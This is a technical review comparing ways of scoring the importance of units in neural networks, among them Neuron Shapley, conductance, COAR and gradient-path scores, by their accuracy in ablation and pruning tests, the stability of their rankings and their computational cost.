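| Filters removed before Inception-v3 is guessing | 30 | about 60 | 25,000 and 100 |
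| Carousel accuracy without the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% | 25 each |
| Carousel accuracy without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% | 25 each |
| PPB accuracy after repair, originally 84.9% | 91.7% | 88.7% | half of PPB each |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 | not given |
| Clean accuracy after stopping the attack, originally 74% | 67% | 53.2% | not given |

During repair, the face classifier reached 88.7% after removing 105 filters selected using conductance, and 91.7% after removing many fewer selected using Shapley values.

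One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected mainly to the last column of the table. To score the filters for overall accuracy, Ghorbani and Zou had used 25,000 images for Shapley values but only 100 for conductance. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least 900 of them were missing from the conductance sample. A filter that matters for birds will not score highly on images without birds. The Shapley run drew enough batches to use each of its 25,000 images about 15 times.

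Ghorbani and Zou took the figure of 100 images from Dhamdhere and colleagues. They maintain that the two runs needed similar amounts of computation, but that depends on how one counts it. When they also tried conductance with 200 images, removing 57 filters reduced Inception-v3 to chance accuracy, compared with 59 before. This suggests that the shortage of images explains little of the gap, although 200 images still cover at most a fifth of the classes. A sample of several thousand would have settled how much it explains.

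The carousel test is better evidence, because both methods used 25 images. The network still recognised 16 of the 25 test images after losing the top 10 filters by conductance, and 5 after losing the top 10 by Shapley value. With 20 filters removed, the counts were 10 and 2. If the two results were independent, the first difference would be about 3.5 standard errors and the second about 2.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation for this class. But Ghorbani and Zou report the comparison with conductance for only one of their four classes.

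The face test also seems to have used the same amount of data for both methods. According to their appendix, both methods scored the filters on half of the PPB images, though they elsewhere describe the 88.7% as a result from 100 images. Either way, the three-point gap is much smaller than the gap in the carousel test.

In the adversarial test, the methods differed most in how much accuracy remained on clean images. Shapley values had an advantage here because V subtracted accuracy on clean images from the attack's success rate. A filter that the network needed for clean images therefore got a lower score and was more likely to stay. Ghorbani and Zou do not specify which smooth output they used in place of V for conductance. If that output reflected only the attack, the conductance scores did not take into account whether the network needed a filter for clean images.

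The other tests also favour Shapley values, because each measures accuracy after replacing filters with their mean outputs, which is exactly how Neuron Shapley computes V. Conductance involves no ablation, and it gives higher scores to filters in narrow layers. That bias might have helped it here, because the early layers of Inception-v3 are narrow and contain many of the filters that matter most. Someone choosing filters to remove can reasonably prefer the score designed for removal, but the comparison does not establish that conductance gives a worse account of how the network processes an image.

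### Removing the least important units first

Engineers who prune a network want to remove as many units as possible without losing performance, so they need a score that ranks the least important units accurately.

Ancona and colleagues tested this on VGG16, an image network with 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They took one layer at a time, removed its filters one by one from lowest-ranked to highest, and added up the increase in loss after every removal. They summed the results over all layers and divided by the number of units. A better ranking makes the loss rise more slowly, so the final figure is smaller. They repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

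| Ranking | Loss area, Fashion-MNIST | Loss area, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Size of weights | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Taylor | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| How often the unit is active | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The sensitivity score is the average size of the loss gradient at a unit. The Taylor score is the size of the gradient times the activation. On CIFAR-10, neither ranked units noticeably better than a random order, probably because a trained network's loss is close to zero on most images and so is its gradient, as in Ancona and colleagues' four-unit example.

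These scores each use a single gradient, however, and Ancona and colleagues did not test a method that averages gradients along a path. Both scores also discard the sign, so they cannot distinguish a harmful unit from a helpful one. The winning score is a filter's mean Shapley value over images plus twice the standard deviation. Ancona and colleagues added the second term because they found that some filters help a great deal on certain images and do harm on others, so their mean is close to zero even though the network depends on them for many images. The added term protects such filters from early removal. They report that this ranking did significantly better than the plain mean, so some of the lead over the gradient scores comes from how they combined the values across images.

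The loss area also suits Shapley values by design. It counts the damage at every stage from a full layer to an empty one, and the Shapley value gives every number of missing units the same weight. The two gradients describe only the intact network. But Shapley values kept their advantage in a more practical test, where Ancona and colleagues pruned fixed shares of VGG16 from the last layer backwards, with only 100 images for scoring and no retraining. They removed 25% or 50% of the units from a network trained on CIFAR-10, and 20% or 40% from one trained to recognise 200 species of birds. Shapley values gave the highest accuracy in all four cases. The Taylor score came second on the birds, while random removal came second on CIFAR-10 when 25% of the units were pruned.

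The ranking matters much less if there is enough data to retrain the network after pruning. Earlier researchers had reported that even random pruning catches up after sufficient fine-tuning, and Ancona and colleagues likewise found that the gap between the rankings shrank as they fine-tuned on more data. The remaining units can learn to replace the removed ones, so retraining can mostly make up for a poor choice of units. Shapley values are most useful for pruning when the original training data are unavailable.

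This makes published results on retrained networks a poor test of importance scores. In *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024) used Shapley values to cut VGG16 from 15 million weights to 0.68 million. After retraining, its error on CIFAR-10 was 7.91%, compared with 5.36% for the full network and 8.48% for the closest rival of similar size. The result was less clear on ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, where their version had an error of 25.20% with 58% less computation and a rival method had 23.85% with 55% less. The methods differ in their scores, pruning schedules and retraining, and Adamczewski and colleagues report the best of three Shapley estimators for each network. One of the three averaged only five to ten random orderings. That would be far too few to rank individual filters in Inception-v3, but it was apparently adequate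 here, where they ranked one layer at a time and retrained afterwards.

*An Effective Information Theoretic Framework for Channel Pruning* (2024) offers a cleaner comparison because it changes only the score used for pruning. On ResNet-56, pruning by Shapley value gave an accuracy of 92.60%, against 92.55% for a score based on the rank of each filter's output and 91.17% for one based on entropy. The 0.05-point difference between the first two is too small to mean anything. On four object-detection networks, pruning by Shapley value instead of weight size raised detection accuracy by between 1.8 and 3.3 points. None of these alternatives to Shapley values is a gradient-path score.

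### Comparing rankings with the best possible choice

If a layer is small enough, one can try every subset of units to find which are best to remove. Adamczewski and colleagues did this with two layers of a digit classifier, one with 10 filters and one with 20. For each group size from one to five, they found the group whose removal did the least damage and scored its overlap with the group each ranking would have chosen, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. They did the same for the best one to five filters to keep.

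| Ranking | Keep, 10 filters | Keep, 20 filters | Remove, 10 filters | Remove, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.702 | 0.332 | 0.916 | 0.330 |
| Shapley value, sampled orderings | 0.676 | 0.452 | 0.918 | 0.372 |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.688 | not computed | 0.944 | not computed |
| Best possible ranking | 0.874 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.740 |

The bottom row shows the limit that all single-unit scores share. With 20 filters, even a ranking built from the answers reached only 0.600 for keeping and 0.740 for removing.

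Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that the exact Shapley ranking comes closest to this ideal. In the smaller layer, it did best when filters were removed, but leave-one-out was slightly ahead when filters were kept, at 0.702 to 0.688. This is surprising because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one filter from the intact network, while keeping five or fewer of ten filters means removing at least half of the layer. In the larger layer, sampled Shapley values were ahead on both tasks. Adamczewski and colleagues suggest that larger layers have more redundancy, so removing a single filter reveals less about its overall role. This fits what is known about backups, but two layers of one small network are weak evidence for a trend.

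### Predicting random ablations

Someone who only wants to know what a given ablation will do can fit a model to examples of ablations. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, treats methods of this kind as a third family, alongside those that remove units and those that use gradients. The best-known example for image networks is COAR, which stands for component attribution via regression. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, designed it to work as follows:

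1. Choose an image and a fraction α of the units to ablate, such as 5%.
2. Ablate a random set of that size by setting the units' weights to zero, and record the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
3. Repeat with many different random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which units are intact. Each unit's coefficient is its score.

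Shah and colleagues then ablated new random sets and correlated the measured margins with the predictions. For ResNet-50, which has 22,720 filters, they had fitted the scores to 100,000 random ablations of 5% of the filters. The correlation averaged 0.65 over images, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of the four rivals. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations in all three networks they tested. The fourth rival used one gradient to estimate the leave-one-out score.

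By squared correlation, COAR explains about 42% of the variation in the margin and leave-one-out explains about 12%. Some of the variation that COAR leaves unexplained is estimation error, and the rest comes from interactions that no sum of single-unit scores can capture.

This test favours COAR more directly than the other tests favour their winners. COAR fits its scores by least-squares regression, which finds the coefficients whose predictions correlate best with the data. With enough samples, no other set of additive scores can do better on new ablations from the same distribution. Shah and colleagues used separate ablations for fitting and testing, so the result isn't due to overfitting. They also varied the fraction ablated in testing. For ResNet-18 scores fitted at 10%, the correlation fell from 0.74 at 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. For ResNet-50, scores fitted at 5% did better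 on small ablations and those fitted at 10% did better on large ones.

On ResNet-50, COAR still did better than leave-one-out with a fifth of its samples. That is 20,000 measurements, fewer than the 22,721 that leave-one-out needs (one per filter, plus one for the intact network), so COAR's lead does not simply reflect a larger number of measurements. Randomly ablating 5% of the filters is more informative per measurement because it tests 1,136 filters at once.

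### Why COAR is not a Shapley value

COAR averages over random sets too, but only over sets of one size. In a large network, ablating exactly 5% of the units is almost the same as ablating each unit independently with a probability of 5%. The regression coefficient of a unit is then the average output when the unit is intact minus the average when it is ablated, apart from a constant that is the same for every unit and does not affect the ranking. This difference is the slope of the multilinear extension at the point where every unit is intact with probability 0.95:

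COAR score of i ≈ ∂f/∂xᵢ (0.95, 0.95, …, 0.95).

The Shapley value is the average of this slope over all probabilities t from 0 to 1, and the leave-one-out score is the slope at t = 1. In the three-unit network, the slope is t(1 − t) for A and B and 2t − t² for C.

| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, t = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| COAR with 5% ablated, t = 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9975 | 1.0925 |
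| Shapley value, average over all t | 0.1667 | 0.1667 | 0.6667 | 1 |

The COAR scores add up to more than the total change of 1, so they lack the efficiency property. But they give A and B some credit, because a random ablation sometimes removes one of them and leaves the network dependent on the other.

For a fragile network like Inception-v3, COAR and Shapley values would probably rank filters very similarly if both used the same V and the same type of ablation. Inception-v3's Shapley values come almost entirely from values of t between 0.9 and 1, and COAR uses 0.95, the midpoint of that range. Under both methods, a filter with one interchangeable backup would score a twentieth as much as an equally important filter with no backup. With two backups, it would score 1/400 as much under COAR and about 1/300 as much under Shapley.

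Shah and colleagues did not include Neuron Shapley in their test, so we don't know how well it would have done. They found that averaging over contexts with a few missing units predicts ablations better than leave-one-out does, and Neuron Shapley's average also includes such contexts. It would be at a disadvantage in a network that keeps working after losing most of its units, because much of its average would then come from contexts with far more units missing than a 5% ablation removes.

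Conductance had several disadvantages in the same test. Shah and colleagues predicted each margin by summing the conductances of the intact filters across the network, which counts the same change in the output once for every layer. The ablation also sets weights to zero, which does not match the baseline that conductance uses. Rescaling the scores layer by layer before adding them might have improved the correlation, but the scores would still not have used any information about the effect of removing units. The test is nevertheless an independent result on different networks, and it agrees in direction with Ghorbani and Zou's comparison.

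COAR can also find filters to remove for repairs. For each filter, Shah and colleagues compared its average score on the images whose predictions they wanted to change with its average on a reference set, relative to the spread of the scores. Removing eight filters chosen this way from ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and preserved its accuracy on other classes. In a version of the network trained to detect blond hair, removing 26 filters raised accuracy on blond men from 47% to 85% but lowered overall accuracy by 5 points. Removing 25 units from a network with a planted backdoor raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 37% to 84%. The success of Neuron Shapley at similar repairs is therefore no evidence that the Shapley weighting itself is necessary. Both methods measure the effects of removing units in many combinations.

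### What each test rewards

In nearly every comparison, the winning score measures units under conditions close to those of the test.

| Test | Best score | What the test shares with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one filter in the intact network | Gradient times activation | Only one filter changes |
| Remove the top filters of Inception-v3 | Neuron Shapley | Same V, same mean ablation |
| Empty a layer from the bottom of the ranking | Shapley value | Every number of missing units counts equally |
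| Ablate a random 5% of filters | COAR | Same ablation, same fraction |
| Choose a few of 10 filters to keep | Leave-one-out, narrowly | Little, since most filters are missing |

A match between score and test is not a problem if the test resembles the intended use. Someone planning to remove 30 filters from a network should choose a score that performs well when 30 filters are missing. But these results cannot be combined to show which score is best overall, because the tests measure different things. The most instructive comparisons are also missing. None of Guan and colleagues, Dixit and colleagues, or Adamczewski and colleagues repeated the Inception-v3 comparison between Shapley values and conductance with equal data, and Shah and colleagues compared COAR with conductance but not with Shapley values. *NeurFlow* (2025) tested several gradient-based scores for ranking neurons and found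 integrated gradients better than most and about level with Gradient SHAP, a related method, but it did not include Shapley values from sampled ablations.

All of these tests use ablation as the standard, except the choice between scores for a particular use. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) question that standard for explaining how a network arrived at an answer. For any one image, many neurons in a ReLU network are inactive, with an activation of exactly zero. Removing active neurons can switch on some of the inactive ones, and the pruned network may then give the original answer through a different set of active neurons.

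To show how heavily pruning can favor neurons that were inactive in the original run, Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that prunes VGG16 for a single image by repeatedly removing the active neurons with the smallest gradient times activation. They deliberately designed it never to remove an inactive neuron. When a tenth of the neurons remained, about 69% of them had been inactive in the original run. For an existing pruning method that learns a gate for each neuron, the figure was about 8%. Gradient times activation and integrating the gradient from zero to the neuron's actual activation both give a score of zero to neurons that were inactive in the original run.

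Khakzar and colleagues prove that an inactive neuron also has a Shapley value of zero if the players are the neurons of a single layer and ablation sets them to zero. This result does not extend to Neuron Shapley, which removes units from all layers together. Suppose an early unit a has an activation of 1, a later unit computes d = ReLU(1 − a), and the output is a + d. In the intact network, d is 0 and the output is 1. If a is ablated, d becomes 1 and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both are removed, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The score for d is wrong as an account of how the intact network produced its answer, because d contributed nothing, but it is right as a guide to ablation, because d compensates when a is removed.

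## How stable the rankings are

With either method, two runs can rank a network's units differently if they use different inputs, use different ablation values or baselines, or if the network is retrained between them. Rankings from sampled Shapley values, but not gradient-path scores, can also differ because the runs draw different random orderings.

If the network, inputs, baseline and number of steps stay the same, conductance gives the same scores every time, apart from rounding. But a ranking for the whole network averages the scores over a sample of inputs, so a different sample gives a different average. A score based on a single gradient can vary more between inputs than the effect it estimates. Suppose the network's output is a unit's activation y, capped at 1. Setting y to zero lowers the output by 0.9 when y is 0.9, and by 1 when y is 1.1. Gradient times activation gives 0.9 in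 the first case but 0 in the second.

### Repeating the random orderings

Ancona and colleagues repeated their pruning test on VGG16 five times. The mean loss area for Shapley values was 0.31 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST, with a standard deviation below 0.005. The pruning results were therefore highly repeatable, but the runs may still have ranked the filters differently. Random removal also had a standard deviation of only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, even though each run removed filters in an unrelated order.

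Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, directly compared the units selected in three separate runs. They looked for attention heads that harm the performance of XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 heads, in classifying whether one sentence follows from another. They used truncated orderings and a bandit rule, as in TMAB-Shapley, and selected the heads whose confidence intervals lay entirely below zero. All three runs selected the same heads. However, they selected only four to nine heads per language, and clearly harmful heads are the easiest to find again. The agreement doesn't show whether the other heads kept their order.

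For a whole ranking, the closest thing to a repeat is the rank correlation of 0.988 between two estimators on SqueezeNet. Larger networks may do much worse. If the true scores have variance τ² across units and each estimate has error variance σ², two independent runs should correlate at about

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

After 3,000 samples, the Shapley values of ordinary filters in Inception-v3 have an estimated standard error of roughly 0.00003. If the filters' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.00003, the scores from two runs would have a correlation of only 0.5 across these filters. Four times as many samples would raise the correlation to 0.8.

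### Changing the inputs

Much of the evidence on how scores vary across inputs comes from language models, where researchers often score the connections between units and call the top-scoring set a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of replacing each connection in GPT-2 small on many inputs. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. For attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, as expected if saturation makes the gradient much too small on some inputs.

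Averaging over inputs removes most of this variation. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the average is 10% of the mean if the standard deviation equals the mean, and 5% if it is half the mean. But the scores of connections near the circuit's cut-off may differ by less than that, so which ones are selected can still depend on the sample.

To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled the inputs with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each new sample. They used three tasks and three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

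Part of this instability comes from the formula for EAP-IG, which only approximates conductance. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used conductance itself in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They proved that if the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the size of their effects, while EAP-IG may not. They then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks and compared the circuits found from different samples in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. The conductance circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, for a similar amount of computation.

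The results for units themselves depend heavily on the size of the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks with 1,000 examples each. Every example has its own list of the top 10% of units. The figures below give the median share of units on a list that appear on at least half of the lists for that task.

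| | Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Recurring share, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Recurring share, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

The high figures for heads and blocks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a large block may score high on almost any prompt, which would make the list stable without revealing much about the task. Under EAP-IG, the recurring units for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and in the two Gemma models more than 93% of the recurring units were feed-forward blocks. The low figures for neurons are still above chance, since hardly any neuron would appear on half of the lists if they were random. On four of the six tasks, ablating the recurring neurons also did clearly more damage than ablating the same number of random ones.

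Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report much greater stability for neurons. They add noise to a text's embeddings, rank neurons by how much their activations change, and silence them from the top until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises tenfold. Across 21 language models, they found that any text longer than ten words or word fragments led to the same critical neurons. But these sets contain only three to nine neurons in most of the models, whereas a list of the top 10% contains more than 20,000. A few neurons with extreme scores can stay at the top even if the order below them changes completely.

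Rephrasing a prompt can affect rankings as much as drawing new examples. Wu and colleagues grouped GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement by sentence template and found two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. But Méloux and colleagues got an average Jaccard index of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased data sets, higher than for redrawn samples. The results may differ because a circuit averaged over many sentences can look stable even if no single sentence uses all of it. In either case, a ranking from one template may not apply to others.

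### Units that help on some inputs and harm on others

Held and Yang scored attention heads on the same sentences translated into 15 languages, so differences in content could not explain differences between the rankings. The rankings correlated strongly for every language except Swahili, which had the least training data. The fifth head in layer six had a positive Shapley value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. A single ranking averaged over all languages would put this head near the bottom, even though removing it would probably make the model worse at Swahili.

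Ancona and colleagues ranked filters by the mean plus twice the standard deviation of their scores because they saw that a filter can help on some images and hurt on others. For example, a filter that responds to blue backgrounds might help the network recognise ships but lead it to mistake aeroplanes for ships. Its positive and negative values cancel out in an average over all the images.

The added term protects such a filter, as four invented cases show:

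| Value on each image | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every image | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| +1 on half, −1 on half | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 on 10%, −1 on 90% | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 on every image | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Ranking filters by the mean puts the filter that harms 90% of images first in line for removal. Adding the standard deviation puts the filter that harms every image first and the filter with mixed effects last.

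Protecting such filters doesn't fully explain why the combined score did better than the mean, because the pruning test measured average loss, which the mean Shapley value already takes into account. Interactions between filters are a likely reason. The mean describes the effect of removing a filter after a random set of others has been removed, but pruning removes a selected set. Removing several filters with large effects on individual images may increase the loss far more than their averages suggest.

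The combined score also has drawbacks. A filter whose helpful and harmful effects are equally large gets a negative score only if it helps on fewer than about 5% of images. The scores no longer add up to total performance. If the values for each image come from only a few orderings, part of the standard deviation is sampling noise, so the score also protects filters that are merely hard to measure.

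Gradient-path scores can cancel in the same way. Wu and colleagues average each connection's signed scores over the prompts before taking the absolute value, so a connection with large but opposite effects can drop out of the circuit. Taking the absolute value on each prompt before averaging would keep the connection, but the scores would no longer distinguish helpful connections from harmful ones.

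### Changing the replacement value

Zero ablation can rank units quite differently from other kinds of ablation. Li and Janson ranked the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small by the damage from ablating each one. They compared each method's ranking with the one they got by replacing each unit's activation with its activation on the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for ablation with the constant that does the least damage. Zero ablation also did the most damage through misleading values, which would explain why its ranking differs the most.

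The replacement value also affects the search for backup heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by single ablation, the AUC was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampled activations and 0.753 with mean activations. When they ranked heads by how much each head's effect grew after the main heads were removed, the AUC was between 0.941 and 0.974 for every replacement. In this case, the choice of which other heads to remove mattered more than the replacement value.

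Other comparisons found little difference. Shah and colleagues got similar COAR scores for a ResNet-18 whether they set activations to zero or halved them. Both changes move activations towards zero, so this result provides little evidence about mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the accuracy lost under zero ablation correlated with the accuracy lost under mean ablation at 0.97 for lists of heads and blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for lists of neurons. These figures describe the damage from removing a whole list, which can be similar even if the two kinds of ablation would rank its members differently.

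For gradient-path scores, the replacement value is the baseline, and the effect of changing it can depend on the task. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the instruction-tuned Llama model, once with activations from an altered prompt and once with the mean activation at each word position. For subject-verb agreement, the two circuits had 25 and 22 connections, and the published overlaps imply that they shared 21. For naming the person who receives something, the circuits had seven and six connections and shared only two.

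In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices together on that naming task in GPT-2 small. These included the scoring method, the ablation, the performance measure and the sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. Much of this low overlap comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit with 10 connections can't have a Jaccard index above 0.05 with one of the median size, 200. The combination of ablation type and altered prompt accounted for 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size.

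Mahale also compared whether circuits of the same size were mainly in early, middle or late layers. The result differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. When the comparison covered both layers and circuit size, 73.2% of all pairs differed. Using the same sample of prompts throughout reduced this by only 0.1 percentage points, while using the same performance measure reduced it to 59.4%. Repeating an analysis on new prompts with the same settings can therefore make a conclusion look more secure than it is.

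### Training the network again

Unlike the other changes, retraining makes it necessary to match units between networks before comparing them, because filter 12 in one network has no particular connection to filter 12 in another. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how similar attention heads are across training runs. They trained 26 kinds of small language model from different random starts, running most kinds 50 times each and those the size of GPT-2 small five times each. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run that attended to the most similar positions. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.7 in the fifth. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during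 training, made the heads considerably more stable.

Some of the dip in the middle layers may come from how heads are matched between runs. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more closely, so a good match for them is easier to find in another run. The comparison also measures only where heads attend, not how important they are. But Bali and colleagues found that in deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important than others in the same layer. A list of a model's most important heads may therefore be hard to reproduce in a retrained copy.

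Changing the training method can also change how importance is distributed. When Ghorbani and Zou trained a SqueezeNet with dropout, its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero than those of the original network. Values that close together would be harder to rank with the same number of samples. They had expected dropout to change the values, but they compared only one network of each kind, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

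### Overlap at the top and rank correlation

Someone who plans to remove k units needs to know how many of the top k would be the same in another run. Rank correlation instead measures whether all the units keep roughly the same positions, which matters more for pruning from the bottom. The two can give opposite answers in a network with 17,216 filters:

| Change between two runs | Overlap of the top 100 | Rank correlation |
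|---|---|---|
| The top 100 stay the same, and the rest are in random order | 100% | about 0.02 |
| The top 100 swap places with the next 100, and the rest stay the same | 0% | above 0.9999 |

Rank correlation gives little weight to the top 100 because they are less than 1% of the filters. Overlap ignores the order below the cut-off, and it can be low just because many units near the cut-off have almost equal scores. Reporting overlap at several cut-offs would reveal this. Reporting the overlap expected by chance also helps, since two random lists of 100 filters would share 0.6 filters on average, while two random lists that each contain 10% of the filters would share a tenth of their entries.

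The Jaccard index is lower than the percentage of members two lists share, and it also falls when the lists differ in length. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over 100 or more redrawn samples before calling a circuit stable. Two lists of equal length score 0.8 when they share about 89% of their members.

Measuring stability need not take many extra passes. For gradient-path scores, one can save each unit's score on every input, then redraw the inputs and average the saved scores again. For Shapley values from ordinary permutation sampling, one can split the orderings into two halves and compute a ranking from each. If the scores from the two halves have a correlation of r, two full runs should have a correlation of about 2r/(1 + r), so 0.6 between the halves would imply 0.75 between full runs. If both halves use the same inputs, however, this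 measures only the noise from the orderings, and one would still have to redraw the inputs to measure how much the ranking depends on them.

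## What each method costs, counted the same way

Researchers report the computation needed for importance scores in hours, samples, gradients or ablated models, so the published figures are hard to compare. Counting everything in forward passes on a single input puts them on one scale. Measuring V once on a batch of 128 images then takes 128 passes.

In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. It computes gradients for both the weights and the activations, and each set takes as much computation as a forward pass, as *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) explains. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the same split for language models. Epoch AI puts the backward-to-forward ratio close to 2:1 for deep convolutional networks with large batches, and between 1:1 and 3:1 in other settings.

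Importance scores need only the activation gradients, so a careful implementation can do a backward pass with about as much compute as one forward pass. The counts below treat a backward pass as two forward passes. This overstates the compute used by gradient-path methods by up to 50%, so any advantage they show is a conservative estimate.

### The formulas

Let n be the number of units and d the number of inputs in each measurement. Let m be the number of random orderings or random ablations, q the share of units removed before an ordering is cut short, and s the number of steps along a path. The examples use Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters.

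| Method | Forward passes | Example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (n + 1) × d | 100 images | 1.7 million |
| Permutation Shapley | m × (n + 1) × d | 3,000 orderings, 128 images each | 6.6 billion |
| Truncated Shapley | m × q × n × d | the same, with 1,500 removals per ordering | 576 million |
| Regression on random ablations | m × d | 100,000 ablations, 100 images | 10 million |
| Conductance | (3s + 1) × d | 50 steps, 100 images | 15,100 |
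| Attribution patching | 4 × d | 100 pairs of inputs | 400 |

Conductance with n steps takes 3n + 1 passes. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which together count as three, and the baseline needs one more forward pass. The same formula applies to attribution patching, which has a single step, and to EAP-IG, which averages the gradient between two prompts. EAP-IG usually uses five steps, so it takes 16 passes per pair of prompts.

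The last two formulas do not include the number of units. *NEAT* (2025) describes both gradient methods and causal tracing, which intervenes on components directly, as computationally intensive for single neurons because they need several passes per input. But for gradients, those passes take the same amount of computation whether the units are neurons or whole layers.

Regression needs roughly as many measurements as there are unknown scores, so its count depends indirectly on n. The bandit rule in TMAB-Shapley lowers the count for truncated sampling by skipping units it has already decided on, but the reduction varies between networks.

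### Recounting Neuron Shapley against conductance

Ghorbani and Zou report that Neuron Shapley and conductance require nearly the same amount of computation. On a cluster of 100 machines with 12 CPU cores each, scoring the filters of Inception-v3 took 21 hours with Neuron Shapley and 19 hours with conductance. They report about 4.5 × 10⁷ forward passes for Neuron Shapley and about 4.6 × 10⁷ gradients for conductance.

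Conductance took that long because it was computed one filter at a time, each on a separate machine. For 17,216 filters, 100 images and 50 steps, that takes 17,216 × 100 × 50 = 8.6 × 10⁷ gradients, nearly twice the printed number. The formula that Shrikumar and colleagues had published two years earlier scores every filter from the same passes, so it needs only 100 × 50 = 5,000 forward-and-backward passes.

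The printed figure for Neuron Shapley doesn't match the procedure Ghorbani and Zou describe. They report 3,000 iterations, most of which stopped after removing fewer than 1,500 filters. Multiplying 3,000 by 1,500 gives 4.5 × 10⁶ measurements of V, a tenth of the printed number. Each measurement used 128 images, so the number of single-image passes is much larger than either figure.

| | Calculation | Forward passes | Neuron Shapley costs more by a factor of |
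|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Shapley | 3,000 × 1,500 × 128 | 576,000,000 | |
| Conductance, 100 images | 100 × 50 × 3 | 15,000 | 38,400 |
| Conductance, 25,000 images | 25,000 × 50 × 3 | 3,750,000 | 154 |

The last row is the fairer comparison, because Neuron Shapley drew its batches from 25,000 images. The factor of about 40,000 at 100 images is partly due to conductance using much less data.

Both ratios depend on several assumptions. Neuron Shapley probably took less computation than estimated here, because 1,500 removals is close to an upper limit and the bandit rule skips some measurements. Counting a backward pass as one forward pass instead of two would raise the ratios to 57,600 and 230. Using the printed 4.5 × 10⁷ measurements would multiply both original ratios by ten.

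Judging by the running time, the number of passes is more likely to be the misprint than the number of iterations. With 3,000 iterations spread over 100 machines, each machine ran 30 iterations in 21 hours, or one every 42 minutes. At 1,500 measurements per iteration, that is 1.7 seconds for a batch of 128 images, or about 76 images a second, which is fast for 12 CPU cores but conceivable. With 30,000 iterations, each machine would have to process about 760 images a second. Inception-v3 takes roughly 11 billion arithmetic operations per image, so this would require more than 8 trillion operations a second, which is more than 12 CPU cores could do.

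The same check works for conductance. Each machine handled about 172 filters in 19 hours, or one every 400 seconds. The passes for one filter can be reused for all the others, so a single machine could have scored the whole network in roughly seven minutes. Scoring it on 25,000 images would have taken the cluster about 17 minutes, compared with 21 hours for Neuron Shapley. This factor of about 75 is reasonably close to the 154 from counting passes.

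A NeurIPS reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper called the reported time misleading, because conductance can be computed much faster, and asked for the cost in network evaluations. The published appendix gives the number of passes, but it still counts conductance one filter at a time.

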